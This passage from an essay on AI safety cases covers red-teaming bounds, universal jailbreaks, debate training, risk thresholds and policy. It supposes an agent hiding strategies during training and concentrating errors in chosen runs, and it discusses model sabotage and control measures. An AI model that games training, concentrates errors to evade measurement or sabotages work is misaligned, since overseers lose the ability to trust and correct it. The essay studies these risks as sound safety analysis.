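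Conformal prediction could supply part of that range, although Clymer and colleagues do not use it. If 19 red-teamers each try to evade the safeguards, a new attacker from the same population has at most a 5 per cent chance of being faster than all of them. Novices are probably slower than professional testers, so their chance is probably lower. But among 1,000 attackers as skilled as the testers, up to 50 on average would be faster than every tester. One of them could also publish a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request, and every novice would then be as fast as that attacker.

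Clymer and colleagues want red-teaming to continue after release, and they want the developer to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. In their example simulation, a universal jailbreak appears suddenly and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold. They acknowledge that the approach would not work for harms an attacker could cause within days.

DeepMind's general safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), identifies the same gap. Red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research. Companies can also argue that they meet a standard instead of estimating risk. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse meet the deployment standard in its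 own policy. The public version is redacted, so outsiders cannot check all the details.

### Honest on average

In a debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human or a simulated human judges the result. Training rewards the winner. Buhl and colleagues hope that honesty will be the best strategy, even on questions too hard for the judge to answer unaided. Their sketch covers an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre, which the company resets after each run. The argument has four parts:

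1. Training has brought the agent close to the best possible play.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers at most a small share of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps that share below ε.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable outcomes with an error rate of ε.

The largest gap is in the first part. A model might avoid certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule this out. They would also prefer probabilistic claims in a real safety case.

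Even a measured ε would leave the fourth part open, because ε is an average. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, ε is 0.001, and five bad actions in one run could do serious harm. If errors are independent, about 0.4 per cent of runs have five or more bad actions. An agent that concentrated its errors in chosen runs could make five errors in 20 per cent of runs without exceeding ε. Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming that every error has the worst possible result, so the argument depends on how much damage the agent could do from inside the data centre.

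Anthropic has published three sketches of safety case components for ASL-4, a level in its safety policy for models more capable than those that need ASL-3 safeguards. Roger Grosse, who wrote them, considers arguments based on a model's internal workings, on control measures and on the incentives that training creates. According to *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a forum post about the sketches, Grosse warns that none of the three fully succeeds in addressing the risk of sabotage.

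### A score below a threshold

A developer can also report a precise number that provides little information about risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes deciding by a risk threshold among its reusable patterns for safety cases. A developer using such a pattern might report a risk score of 0.18 against a threshold of 0.25 and conclude that the system is acceptable.

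If the score is the share of test prompts that led to a harmful answer, the conclusion depends on the number of prompts. With 18 harmful answers to 100 independent prompts, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 0.256, just above the threshold. With 180 out of 1,000, the bound is about 0.20, so the system passes. These bounds apply to real use only if the prompts are a fair sample of it.

If the score is a weighted mixture of ratings, an assessor cannot calculate a bound until the developer explains what varies from one measurement to the next. The developer also needs to justify the threshold, because harmful answers to a quarter of prompts might be tolerable if the prompts are rare and difficult attacks, but not if they are ordinary questions.

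### The dispute over method

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise the frontier cases from the standpoint of safety engineering. They object most to the timing, because most of these cases justify releasing a finished model by how it behaves in tests. They argue that aircraft are safe to deploy because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and that test flights are only one part of the evidence. They conclude that a safety case should begin with hazards at the start of development and continue until the system is retired.

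They also find faults in the arguments themselves. In the cyber template, for instance, the claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The reviewers of DeepMind's case found the same defect in it. If the evidence were a statistical bound, an author would need that missing argument to defend the sampling assumptions.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at the Australian research agency CSIRO, think traditional methods are not enough for modern AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. There may be no correct answer to test against, so evaluators compare the model with people or with an older system. When a company builds on another firm's model, that model may also change without notice.

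The two positions are largely compatible. An early hazard analysis would identify the events testers need to count to calculate any bound. But it would not predict every ability that emerges in training, and a bound for one version of a model is weak evidence about a version that replaces it overnight.

Other researchers want much stronger bounds, and Goemans and colleagues mention "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches that aim to produce systems with high-assurance quantitative guarantees. The reviewers of DeepMind's case point out that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees when the target is around one failure in a billion. For now, it is more useful to ask for a modest bound on a clearly defined event, stated with its sample size and assumptions.

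Some critics doubt that developers should write safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to documents written only to confirm a decision.

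Anthropic also publishes risk reports on possible sabotage by its models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot report in October 2025 and the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. A risk report needs the same statistical details as a safety case, because a rate is hard to interpret without a sample size.

### What policy asks for

Governments and companies have so far asked mainly for assessments and explanations. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in 2024, emphasise comprehensive safety assessments, and Goemans and colleagues consider safety cases consistent with the commitments. The EU's AI Act does not state an acceptable failure rate, an omission Levy and Perl object to.

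Companies set many of the detailed requirements themselves. Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has committed to safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists capability thresholds that would call for stronger protection across the industry. It leaves legal requirements that exceed or differ from its own to separate documents.

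Businesses that build on frontier models also need this evidence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a fictional company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. Much as a carmaker needs evidence about a distance estimator, the company would benefit from a safety case for the model that it could include in its own safety case, but frontier developers do not currently provide one.
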